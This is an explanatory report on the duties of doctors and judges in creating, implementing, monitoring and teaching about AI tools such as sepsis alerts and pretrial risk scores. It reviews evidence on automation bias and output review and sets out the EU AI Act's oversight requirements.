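# The duties of doctors and judges over the life of an AI tool: creation, implementation, monitoring and education

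## The tools, the stages and the people involved

Hospitals and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate risks, read medical images and handle text. When they adopt such a tool, they usually promise that a doctor or judge will stay "in the loop". This often amounts to output review, in which a professional checks each result before acting on it. Doctors and judges can also have lifecycle duties, which concern the tool itself. Somebody has to decide what the tool should predict, test it on local cases, notice when it gets worse, and keep colleagues up to date on what it can and cannot do.

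### The kinds of tool and how common they are

A prediction tool uses facts about a person to estimate the chance of some event, usually expressed as a score. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 American hospitals. They found that 70% used AI to predict inpatients' risks or how their condition would change, and 59% used it to find outpatients who need closer follow-up. Courts use prediction tools in bail decisions to estimate whether a defendant will return to court or be arrested again if released.

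Image-reading tools mark or classify what they find in a scan, and 55% of the surveyed hospitals had one. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid by ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a benign cyst, while the tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient could receive unnecessary and harmful care. If the endocrinologist rejects it, they have to write down their reasons and reassure the patient, who comes to harm if the tool was right.

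Text tools draft, summarise, research or transcribe. The newer ones use generative AI models, which compose new text. The most common AI tool of any kind in American hospitals is the ambient scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the clinical note; 73% of hospitals used one. Fewer used AI to write messages to patients (42%), discharge summaries (34%) or chart summaries for a nursing handover (33%). Text can be wrong in more ways than a score can. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, point out that fluent output may omit an important alternative diagnosis, build on a false premise or sound more certain than it should.

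Hospitals have adopted these tools quickly. In 2025, 77% used generative AI in some form, up from 31.5% in the 2024 survey used in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025). Part of the increase may reflect a difference in what was counted, since the earlier figure is for tools integrated with the electronic health record. In 2025, 61% of hospitals used integrated tools, still nearly double the 2024 figure. The 2025 survey also relied on one informed respondent per hospital, so it may count an AI scribe used in a single clinic the same as one used on every ward.

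Recent surveys of AI use in courts mostly cover text tools. According to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), more than 60% of the American federal judges who answered a December 2025 survey had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the main use (30%), followed by document review (15.5%). The researchers sampled 502 judges at random and 112 replied, so judges interested in AI may be overrepresented. The survey covered chatbots and legal research products but not pretrial risk scores, which American courts had well before generative AI arrived.

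Judges' use of AI in Brazil has risen sharply, Motta (2026) reports in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*. Only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose when they use it, according to data from the country's National Council of Justice, which makes the practice hard for outsiders to track.

Judges use text tools in quite different ways. According to Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the Northwestern survey, feeds court filings into a tool that produces a timeline of the case. He may also ask it for questions to put to a lawyer, and once he has decided, he sometimes has it draft the ruling. English judges use AI to suggest anonymised versions of judgments they have already written, according to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench*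 (2026). A minister said in the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Proceedings* (2026) that the courts service there is also piloting automated transcription to assist judges.

### A sepsis alert and a pretrial risk score

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs, and it can worsen within hours. Sepsis alert software calculates a score from the patient's electronic health record, using temperature, heart rate, blood pressure, laboratory results, age and existing illnesses, and recalculates it during the patient's stay. When the score passes a threshold, the software alerts the nurse or doctor looking after the patient, who decides whether to examine the patient, order blood tests, start antibiotics and fluids, or override the alert and carry on as before. Lowering the threshold catches more cases early but also interrupts staff over more patients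 who do not have sepsis.

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home before trial, and on what conditions. A pretrial risk score estimates the chance that a released defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The Public Safety Assessment, used in some American courts, draws on nine facts about the defendant's age, current charge, and criminal and court record. It produces one score from one to six for missing court, another for a new arrest, and a flag for possible violence. A local table matches each combination of scores to a recommendation, such as release with reminders of court dates or release under supervision. The judge sees the result at an early hearing and may follow or override the recommendation. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and some people would not call the tool AI, but people still had to choose the nine facts and write the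 table, and someone has to check that the scores remain accurate.

The alert's threshold and the court's table are both part of a tool's configuration, the local settings that determine how it behaves. Two hospitals with identical software can therefore have quite different alerts, and two counties that use the same score can treat the same defendant differently.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

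In its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the European Commission's expert group on AI distinguished three roles for people overseeing an AI system. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision the system makes. A human on the loop intervenes in the design and then monitors the system as it runs. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides whether, when and how to use it. For the sepsis alert, the nurse who answers each alarm is in the loop. A team that helps design the alert and reviews its performance every month is on the loop, and a medical director who can switch it off is in command.

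Other authors define "human in the loop" differently. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, note the lack of standard terminology and use the phrase in two senses themselves. In the narrow sense, the system cannot function without a person, who often takes part in its decisions or authorises its actions. The wide sense covers any design in which human input has a practical effect on a model's development, deployment, supervision or governance. Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development*, also take the wide view but require people to have explicit roles, decision authority and points of intervention across the life of the system.

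The choice between the narrow and wide definitions matters in practice. A hospital whose nurses answer every sepsis alarm meets the narrow definition even if nobody there has ever compared the alarms with patients' outcomes. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) want regulators to choose among the many roles a human might play, and warn against carelessly placing a person in the process. The wide definition suits that purpose better, as long as it still requires explicit roles. Under this definition, a human is in the loop when a person has a defined part in building the tool, running it or acting on its outputs.

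### Four stages and the question each one answers

There are many ways to divide the life of an AI tool into stages. Suksakul and colleagues list problem formulation, design, development, deployment, monitoring, maintenance and further iteration. *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026), which concerns medical AI, uses stages based on the buyer's position, which are before procurement, during procurement, during a trial period and in deployment. For doctors and judges, it is simplest to sort the work by the question they must answer.

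| Stage | Question | For the sepsis alert | For the pretrial risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | What should the tool do? | What counts as sepsis, and how many hours of warning are useful? | Should it predict missed court dates, any new arrest, or only violence? |
| Implementation | Is it fit for use here? | Does it work on this hospital's patients, and at what threshold? | Do the scores hold for local defendants, and what should each one lead to? |
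| Monitoring | Is it still working? | Does it still catch cases after the laboratory changes a test? | Do the scores still match outcomes after a change in bail law? |
| Education | Do its users know what they need to know? | Do new nurses know which patients the alert tends to miss? | Do judges know what chance of a missed hearing a "4" stands for? |

The monitoring questions concern drift, a change in a tool's performance caused by changes in cases, data, practice or the software. A hospital that finds drift may have to return to implementation and pick a new threshold, or return to creation and ask whether the alert was predicting the right thing. So the table shows only the order in which the questions first come up.

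Education has no fixed place in that order, because staff leave and software changes. *FUTURE-AI* (2023), an international consensus guideline for AI in healthcare, recommends that developers provide manuals, tutorials or hands-on sessions suited to specialists, nurses, technicians and other users. Doctors can contribute long before the training starts. The strategies in *Drawing Out Legal Risks* include checking, while the hospital tries out a tool, that its metrics reflect the harms doctors are seeing, and working out with doctors how they will report new errors.

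### Developers, deployers and users

The developer builds the tool or places it on the market. The deployer is the hospital, court or agency that puts it into use, and the user is the doctor, nurse, judge or clerk who works with its outputs. A deployer can also name a doctor or judge as professional lead, responsible for a particular duty during the tool's life.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* divides the work among three groups. Developers define the intended use, document the limitations and validate updates. Healthcare organisations handle procurement, local evaluation, training, monitoring and incident response. Clinicians interpret the output in light of the individual patient. The paper splits the work this way because an endoscopist may be unable to inspect the training data, alter an update or detect drift alone. Yet hospitals often treat clinicians as the final safeguard,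 even though clinicians often lack the expertise and capacity for that role, according to *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*.

A hospital can be both a user and a developer of AI tools. About half of the AI-using hospitals in the survey by Richwine and colleagues said they had self-developed tools. The researchers think that most of these are commercial models that the hospital has modified, for instance with its own prompts. A hospital that rewrites the prompts of a discharge-summary tool has taken on some of the developer's work, and probably some of the testing that goes with it. Larger hospitals and those with high operating margins were more likely to develop their own tools, which is somewhat reassuring because they are also more likely to have the staff to do so.

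In American courts, a single judge's chambers can be the deployer. A third of the judges in the Northwestern University survey permitted or encouraged AI in their chambers, about 20% prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. A judge who opens a chatbot account for chambers work is both user and deployer. Unless the wider court tests and monitors the tool locally, either that judge does it or nobody does.

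### How courts differ from hospitals

Doctors often learn what happened to a patient after a tool made its prediction, and can check the prediction against it. According to Baydili and colleagues, a diagnostic tool's validity depends partly on the reference standard, the accepted test or diagnosis that serves as the right answer. For example, hospital reviewers can go through last month's charts and count how many patients with sepsis set off the alert, and how many alerts were for patients without it. These counts are imperfect because doctors disagree about borderline cases, and prompt treatment after an alert may prevent the deterioration that the tool predicted. Baydili and colleagues also warn that high accuracy on past records does not establish that a tool is useful, which depends on whether patients do better. Hospitals can count those outcomes as well.

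A pretrial risk score can be checked against outcomes only for defendants who were released. Court records show whether they came back, but not what detained defendants would have done, so a judge who detains someone harmless never finds out. Even a perfect forecast would not settle how much risk justifies detention, which is a legal and moral question. Much of judging involves similar questions, such as whether a sentence is proportionate or which home is better for a child, and later records don't provide an agreed answer to them. An appeal court may reverse a ruling, but the reversal is another judgment and can't be treated like a laboratory result. Whether a tool's output can be checked depends more on the question than on whether a court or a clinic uses the tool. Both can check a transcript against the recording, for example.

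Judges must also be independent of the bodies that buy and run their tools. Unlike a hospital, which can ask its doctors to follow a sepsis protocol, a government may not tell a judge how to rule, and in criminal cases the state is also a party. Yet in England and Wales an agency of the Ministry of Justice administers the courts and runs the transcription pilot. Asked in December 2025 about safeguards for AI in the courts, a minister answered that the independent judiciary has its own procedures and policies (Ministry of Justice, *Courts*, 2025). The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026) states that AI is to support judicial decision-making without replacing it, and that its use must safeguard judicial independence. Senior judges work with the courts service and the ministry on pilots, training and governance.

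That sort of cooperation is easy enough to accept for transcription but more delicate for a risk score, because an agency that writes the table of recommendations can influence every bail hearing without speaking to a judge. Choosing a professional lead is therefore harder in a court than in a hospital.

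## What checking each output catches and what it misses

Checking each output seems a natural safeguard because a doctor or judge who knows the case can notice when the tool gets it wrong. How often they notice depends on what the tool lets them change, how much time they have, and whether they have already seen its answer.

### Approving, deciding and conversing

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort ways of involving a person in an AI system by how far that person's input can change the result. They borrow from computability theory, where a program may pause to consult an outside source called an oracle. In their version the person is the oracle, and a consultation counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results. A program that asks a doctor questions but ignores the answers therefore doesn't count as consulting the doctor.

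The weakest arrangement is trivial monitoring, in which the person can only approve what the tool is doing or stop it. For example, a nurse might watch a pump that adjusts a patient's sedation by itself and have no control except a stop button.

In an endpoint action, a person makes a single decision after the tool finishes its work. Pretrial risk scores usually work this way. PBS Wisconsin describes a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, for a man who had three pending cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution asked for $300 in cash and the defence asked for release without payment. Asmus, who had to decide, called it "a close call" and followed the risk score, which favoured release.

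Involved interaction consists of several exchanges, and each can affect the result. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge, works roughly like this when he uses AI at several points in a case. So does a doctor who asks a chatbot for possible diagnoses, adds a test result and asks again.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because each question from the tool reveals something about how it is reaching its answer. But after a long exchange it is hard to tell whose input caused a mistake, and many small exchanges can look like careful scrutiny even if they barely change the output. Their argument is also mostly theoretical, and they did not test whether involved interaction reduces errors.

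### Five places where review can fail

The same paper groups failures into five categories:

- **The machine:** a sepsis alert gives a misleading score for a type of patient it has rarely encountered.
- **The workflow:** a court gives the judge two minutes per defendant, or a warning arrives too late to act on.
- **The interface between person and machine:** a judge sees a "4" and doesn't know what it means.
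- **The person:** a reviewer is tired, lacks the courage to object, or shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to its rejection.
- **Outside circumstances:** a law or an employer makes unreasonable demands.

Several of these problems can occur at once, as in Chiodo and colleagues' example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The driver, an employee, could brake or take over but had had nothing to do for 19 minutes. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision and spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying them as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, and alone bore the legal liability.

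A more attentive driver might have prevented the death, but the arrangement made it hard to pay attention and made the warning useless. A doctor who has signed off hundreds of accurate AI-drafted notes is in a similar position when the next one contains a dangerous mistake. Chiodo and colleagues expect approve-or-stop arrangements to be especially prone to fatigue and automation bias. When a person makes a single decision at the end, they worry more about confusing outputs and lack of time, because there is no later check.

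### How many errors a reviewer removes

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who checks them all catches 60% of the errors, which leaves 20, but also wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 19. The total falls from 50 to 39, a net reduction of one error for every 91 reviews. At two minutes per review, that is about three hours for each error removed.

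The result depends heavily on the catch rate:

| Share of errors caught | Old errors left | New errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 19 | 59 |
| 38% | 31 | 19 | 50 |
| 60% | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 80% | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| 100% | 0 | 19 | 19 |

By this count, a reviewer who catches fewer than 38% of the errors adds more errors than they remove. Improving the tool makes it harder for the reviewer to help. If the tool made only 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who overturned 2% of the 990 correct ones would add about 20 errors. Even a reviewer who caught all 10 original errors would then leave about twice as many as the tool made alone.

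This treats all errors as equally bad, but a missed case of sepsis is much worse than an unneeded blood test, and a hospital may reasonably accept several unneeded tests to avoid one missed case. A hospital that promises safety through review should still have some idea of both rates, because it can't tell from the catch rate alone whether review is helping.

### Doctors who see a wrong answer

Experiments suggest that clinicians sometimes catch few of the errors in AI output. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored an average of 73.3%, compared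 with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

This study was small, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong half the time. It also compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how the doctors would have done without any. Still, the errors lowered the doctors' scores even though they could reject the advice or look things up elsewhere.

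Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI tool's errors, but perhaps not enough. In Dratsch and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. They would have misclassified some of these scans unaided, so automation bias doesn't explain every mistake. But if reviewers caught only 46% of errors in the calculation above, review would be only slightly better than no review.

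The problem is older than chatbots. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when the software wrongly indicated that a drug was unsuitable for the patient.

Nicholson Price, a law professor, gave Michigan Law some reasons clinicians miss AI errors. Many don't have time to double-check, and people tend to defer to a machine that is usually right. Many doctors also finished their training without learning to look for such errors. Sometimes no suitable reviewer is available. If a tool brings eye care to a town without an ophthalmologist, requiring one to confirm each result removes most of the tool's value.

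Price thinks hospitals should specify what the person in the loop is there to do. Explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking whether the result is accurate, and someone could be excellent at the first and bad at the second.

### Judging before seeing the tool's answer

If a wrong answer from an AI distorts people's judgment, an obvious remedy is to have them judge the case before they see the answer. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 laypeople in Spain. Each participant read three criminal cases with witness statements and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system gave assessments that fitted the evidence in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. About half the participants judged each case first, then confirmed or changed their judgment after seeing the AI's assessment. The others saw the assessment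 before judging.

In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's mistake gave the right answer, against 36.8% of those who had already seen it. Once the first group had seen the mistake too, only 43.2% of their answers were right, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34.2% at the same step. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong assessment outright, but another 67 moved to "medium", which was also wrong. A court that counted only outright acceptance would therefore have missed most of the wrong answers.

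Seeing a correct assessment first seemed to help. Of the participants who saw the AI's answer first, 63.2% judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged unaided.

Agudo and colleagues then ran a larger experiment in which 260 Spanish speakers rated the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI was wrong in three cases. When the evidence in those cases pointed to innocence, people who judged first gave an average rating of 18.1, and people who had seen the AI's answer gave 28.2. When it pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. The benefit of seeing a correct answer first was no longer statistically significant. With the AI's answer on screen, about 30% of each group got all three misleading cases right, so judging first again did not improve the decisions people made with the AI's help in these cases.

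The participants were not judges, and real trials are rarely as clear-cut as these cases. Agudo and colleagues also cite more favourable evidence from an experiment by Green and Chen on pretrial risk, in which people were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's assessment and then predicted again. Judging first seems worth doing where it takes little extra effort, as long as someone records the first judgment. Agudo and colleagues suggest sending disagreements between person and machine to an outside auditor or a committee. That would make use of the person's unaided judgment before the AI's answer could distort it.

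### A randomised trial in Dane County

Laboratory studies can show that wrong answers mislead people, but not whether a tool improves decisions in practice. Dane County tested the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor pretrial risk score, in a randomised trial. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff numbered cases as they came in, and the judge received a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the number was even. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Sometimes the defence also told the judge about the defendant's job and family.

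In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first-arrest cases, comparing cash bail with signature bonds, which require no payment. The judge's decision differed from the AI tool's recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge couldn't see the recommendation, and in 24.5% when the judge could. In 162 of the 232 cases where the judge saw the recommendation and decided differently, the tool had recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond.

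The researchers also wanted to know whether the decisions became more accurate. Court records can't show how defendants given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But because of randomisation, the groups with and without the score should contain about the same share of people who would get into trouble, so researchers can calculate the change in mistakes without knowing how many the judge makes overall. If showing the score leads to three more signature bonds per 100 cases, and one of those three people is arrested again, the judge makes one more mistaken release but two fewer unnecessary bail orders, which is one fewer mistake in total.

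The score made no significant difference on this measure. In the version published the following year, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) report that the judge's misclassification rate was unchanged. Following the score automatically would have been worse, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. Although the judge did better than both the score and a large language model, the 2024 analysis found that the judge's overrides were not necessarily correct.

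The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), similarly found modest changes in decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. But new criminal activity was almost the same in the two arms of the trial, at 28% with the score and 27% without. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

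Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants very well in Dane County. Bail also seems to have had little effect, since they estimate that about 95% of defendants would have behaved the same way whatever the bail decision. If so, reviewing each score more carefully could hardly have helped. The county needed to ask whether the score worked on local defendants and whether bail decisions made any difference.

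Raji and Liu (2025) doubt, in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, that the Dane County trial can predict the effects of full use. They note that the data they examined came from one judge, who saw the score in only half the cases. People like to be consistent, so a judge may ignore a score that is often missing and rely on it more once it is always there. Raji and Liu support this with a model and simulations, not a second trial. Their objection is a good reason for caution about the size of the effect, but the Dane County result is not an outlier. Dyevre (2026) reviews the wider literature in *Man and Machine* and concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

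### Kentucky's judges and the opposite problem

Kentucky made pretrial risk assessment mandatory statewide in 2011, so its judges always had the scores, but many didn't follow the recommendations. According to *Roadblock to Reform*, a report by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac for the American Constitution Society, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the tool's recommendations. It rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. The median judge overruled the default of release without monetary bail for about two-thirds of these defendants.

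The Intercept (2020) reports Stevenson's finding that releases without bail payment rose by 13 percentage points in the tool's first months. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016 as judges returned to their old habits. A court that evaluated the tool after three months would have greatly overestimated its lasting effect.

*Roadblock to Reform* attributes some of this to elections, since a judge who releases someone on a low score may later face voters who think the judge is soft on crime. Chiodo and colleagues would call that an outside circumstance. The judges may also have had good reasons to override some of the recommendations. Release rates measure whether judges followed the recommendations, but not whether the recommendations were right.

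Agudo and colleagues cite a finding that officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the people it classed as high risk went on to reoffend, but that doesn't prove automation bias, since 18% could still be well above the average. An override rate is informative only when someone compares the overrides with outcomes.

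### Two court orders that nobody checked

In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI-generated errors. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's opinion in a securities case contained invented quotations and misdescribed precedents. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes in education named people who weren't parties to the case and quoted words that weren't in the law.

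Both judges explained themselves in letters that Senator Charles Grassley released that October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft. Both chambers had issued the drafts before the usual review, which would have included a citation check.

These cases tell us little about how good judges are at spotting AI errors, because the review in which they would have looked for them never took place. That review would also have been much easier than judging a risk score, since a clerk can compare a quotation with the original. Wingate has since required a second clerk to review each draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. This makes a skipped check easier to notice, which probably helps more here than another reminder to be careful.

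### When radiologists and software did better together

Some of the best evidence that review can work comes from breast screening. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomised about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

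Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the control group. False positives were about the same (1.5% with AI and 1.4% without), and radiologists had 44% fewer readings with AI. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This showed that screening with AI was no worse, but not that it was better.

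This result is compatible with the finding that false suggestions misled radiologists, because accurate software can mislead a radiologist now and then and still help overall. Dratsch and colleagues chose cases to show what happens when a suggestion is wrong, whereas MASAI counted every case, including the many in which the software was right. The software in MASAI also assigned second readers to the mammograms most likely to show cancer. The trial tested the marks and this sorting together, so its results don't show how much each contributed to the benefit.

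### Reviewing fewer outputs

MASAI kept a radiologist on every case, but a hospital or court could go further and have people review only the outputs the tool is uncertain about, or only those that someone appeals. To compare these options with full review, the example below reuses the earlier figures: 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors but wrongly overturn 2% of the correct outputs. The other numbers are made up for illustration.

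| What people review | Number of reviews | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 39 |
| 200 uncertain cases, containing 35 of the errors | 200 | 32 |
| 200 uncertain cases, containing 10 of the errors | 200 | 48 |
| Appeals from half of those wronged and a tenth of the rest | 120 | 37 |
| Appeals from a fifth of those wronged and a tenth of the rest | 105 | 46 |

Reviewing fewer outputs can leave fewer errors, because the reviewer has fewer chances to overturn a correct one. The reviewer may also catch more errors with extra time for each case. But limiting review to uncertain cases works only if the tool is uncertain when it is wrong. In the third row, the tool's uncertainty is unrelated to its errors, and review achieves almost nothing. Text tools are a particular worry because they can be wrong in fluent, confident prose.

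In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) argue for review on appeal, where the tool makes the initial decision and a person reviews it only if someone affected asks. They argue that this saves scarce expertise, gives patients a voice, and brings in facts the tool doesn't have. For example, if a tool ranks patients for a kidney transplant partly by distance from the donor, a reviewer might make an exception for a patient in Hawaii, where every organ has to travel unusually far.

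Another proposal borrows from the way courts handle appeals. Reviewers could defer to the tool on questions of pure accuracy, such as whether a spot on an X-ray needs another look, and intervene only for clear errors. They would judge questions of fairness afresh, without deferring to the tool. A central team could look at many appeals together and find patterns that no single case reveals. One healthcare algorithm used the cost of care as a stand-in for need, and so recommended fewer resources for Black patients than for equally ill white patients. A reviewer looking at one patient's file could easily have missed this bias.

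The main objection is that people who don't appeal go unprotected. In the table's fourth row, 25 of the 50 people the tool wronged never get a review, and there is no reason to expect them to be a random half. Cohen and colleagues recognise that those who appeal may be the people with more resources, and suggest free "appeal assistants", modelled on public defenders. They also admit that little direct evidence compares review on appeal with other designs.

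Assistants would help people who know about a decision and want to challenge it. They would do little for a patient whom a sepsis alert failed to flag, because the patient doesn't know that the software made a prediction and may be too ill to ask. A defendant in jail can appeal against detention, but he may lose his job before a court hears the appeal. Appeals suit slower decisions that people know about, such as a place on a waiting list. For other decisions, the hospital or court has to look for errors itself.

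## What laws and professional guidelines require

Few laws yet oblige a hospital or court to look for an AI tool's errors. The European Union's AI Act goes further than most, but its main duties for medical and judicial tools start in December 2027 at the earliest. Some courts, such as those in California and Brazil, have their own binding rules. Most of the rest is guidance that hospitals and judges do not have to follow.

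### Which tools the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, applies directly in every member state. Its heaviest duties fall on the developers (called "providers" in the Act) and deployers of high-risk systems.

A medical tool usually counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act because the AI is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an assessment by an outside body. A sepsis alert would normally meet both conditions, because EU device law requires outside assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The *FUTURE-AI* guideline overstates the Act's scope when it says that all healthcare AI is classified as high-risk. Appointment software isn't a medical device, and a scribe that only drafts notes may not be one either.

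In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. The definition now excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance, unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. A feature that tidies the layout of a scanner's worklist would probably be excluded, but one that sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans would probably still count, because a fault could delay an urgent diagnosis.

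Annex III of the Act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. A tool that drafts rulings is therefore likely to be high-risk. The Act's preamble excludes purely administrative help, such as anonymising judgments.

A tool that turns court filings into a timeline is harder to classify. The Act exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, including narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work. A developer relying on this exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the tool. The European Union shortened the registration form in 2026 but kept both duties, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

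A pretrial risk score is even harder to classify. The Act bans tools that predict crime solely from a person's profile or personality traits, and its preamble excludes simple software that only carries out rules written by people from the definition of AI. A score that a judge weighs alongside the facts of the arrest is probably lawful and high-risk, but a lawyer could argue that it is banned or that it isn't AI.

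### What developers and deployers must do about oversight

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers should be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias. *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a review that has not been peer-reviewed, highlights that overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system to prevent harm.

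Being able to stop a system isn't enough to oversee it well. The driver of the Uber test car could brake, but the warning came too late for effective oversight. However, Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so a developer can comply by making good oversight possible, even if nobody measures how well it works.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the developer's instructions and to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (Springlex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, 2024). Both duties were still in the Act after the Omnibus, as it stood on 27 July 2026 (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*).

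The Act's requirements for training, authority and support each rule out a familiar arrangement. A nurse lacks training if she has never learned which patients the sepsis alert misses, and she may lack authority if she needs a consultant's permission to dismiss an alarm. "Support" is vaguer, but a judge with two minutes per defendant seems unlikely to have enough of it. The Act also lets deployers organise their own staff, so it doesn't say whether the overseer should be a doctor, a judge or someone else.

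Besides their duties in each case, deployers must monitor the tool in line with its instructions, tell the developer about risks and suspend use if the tool seems dangerous. They must keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative enough for the tool's purpose.

Under Article 27 of the Act, courts and other public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most of the high-risk tools in Annex III. This requirement covers judicial tools, such as a court's drafting tool, but not medical devices that are high-risk only because of product law, such as a hospital's sepsis alert. The European Union has since made the assessment easier by letting deployers refer to a data protection assessment they have already done. Its AI Office, which supervises parts of the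 Act, must also produce a template questionnaire.

### When a hospital or court becomes the developer

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer takes on the developer's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Choosing a threshold within the range the developer allows probably isn't a substantial modification. A court that sets up a general chatbot to propose rulings may well have changed the chatbot's purpose.

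The original developer then has to help. The European Union said in 2026 that this help can include technical documents, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A hospital or court would need these to check its modified tool.

The developer owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could say this in its terms, and a court that made such a change anyway would take on the developer's duties without knowing the system as well as the developer does. European hospitals that modify commercial models should read those terms before rewriting prompts.

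### When the duties start

The Omnibus delayed most of the duties described so far. The European Union explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities meant to enforce the Act.

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Staff AI literacy (Article 4) | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including judicial tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
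| High-risk products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

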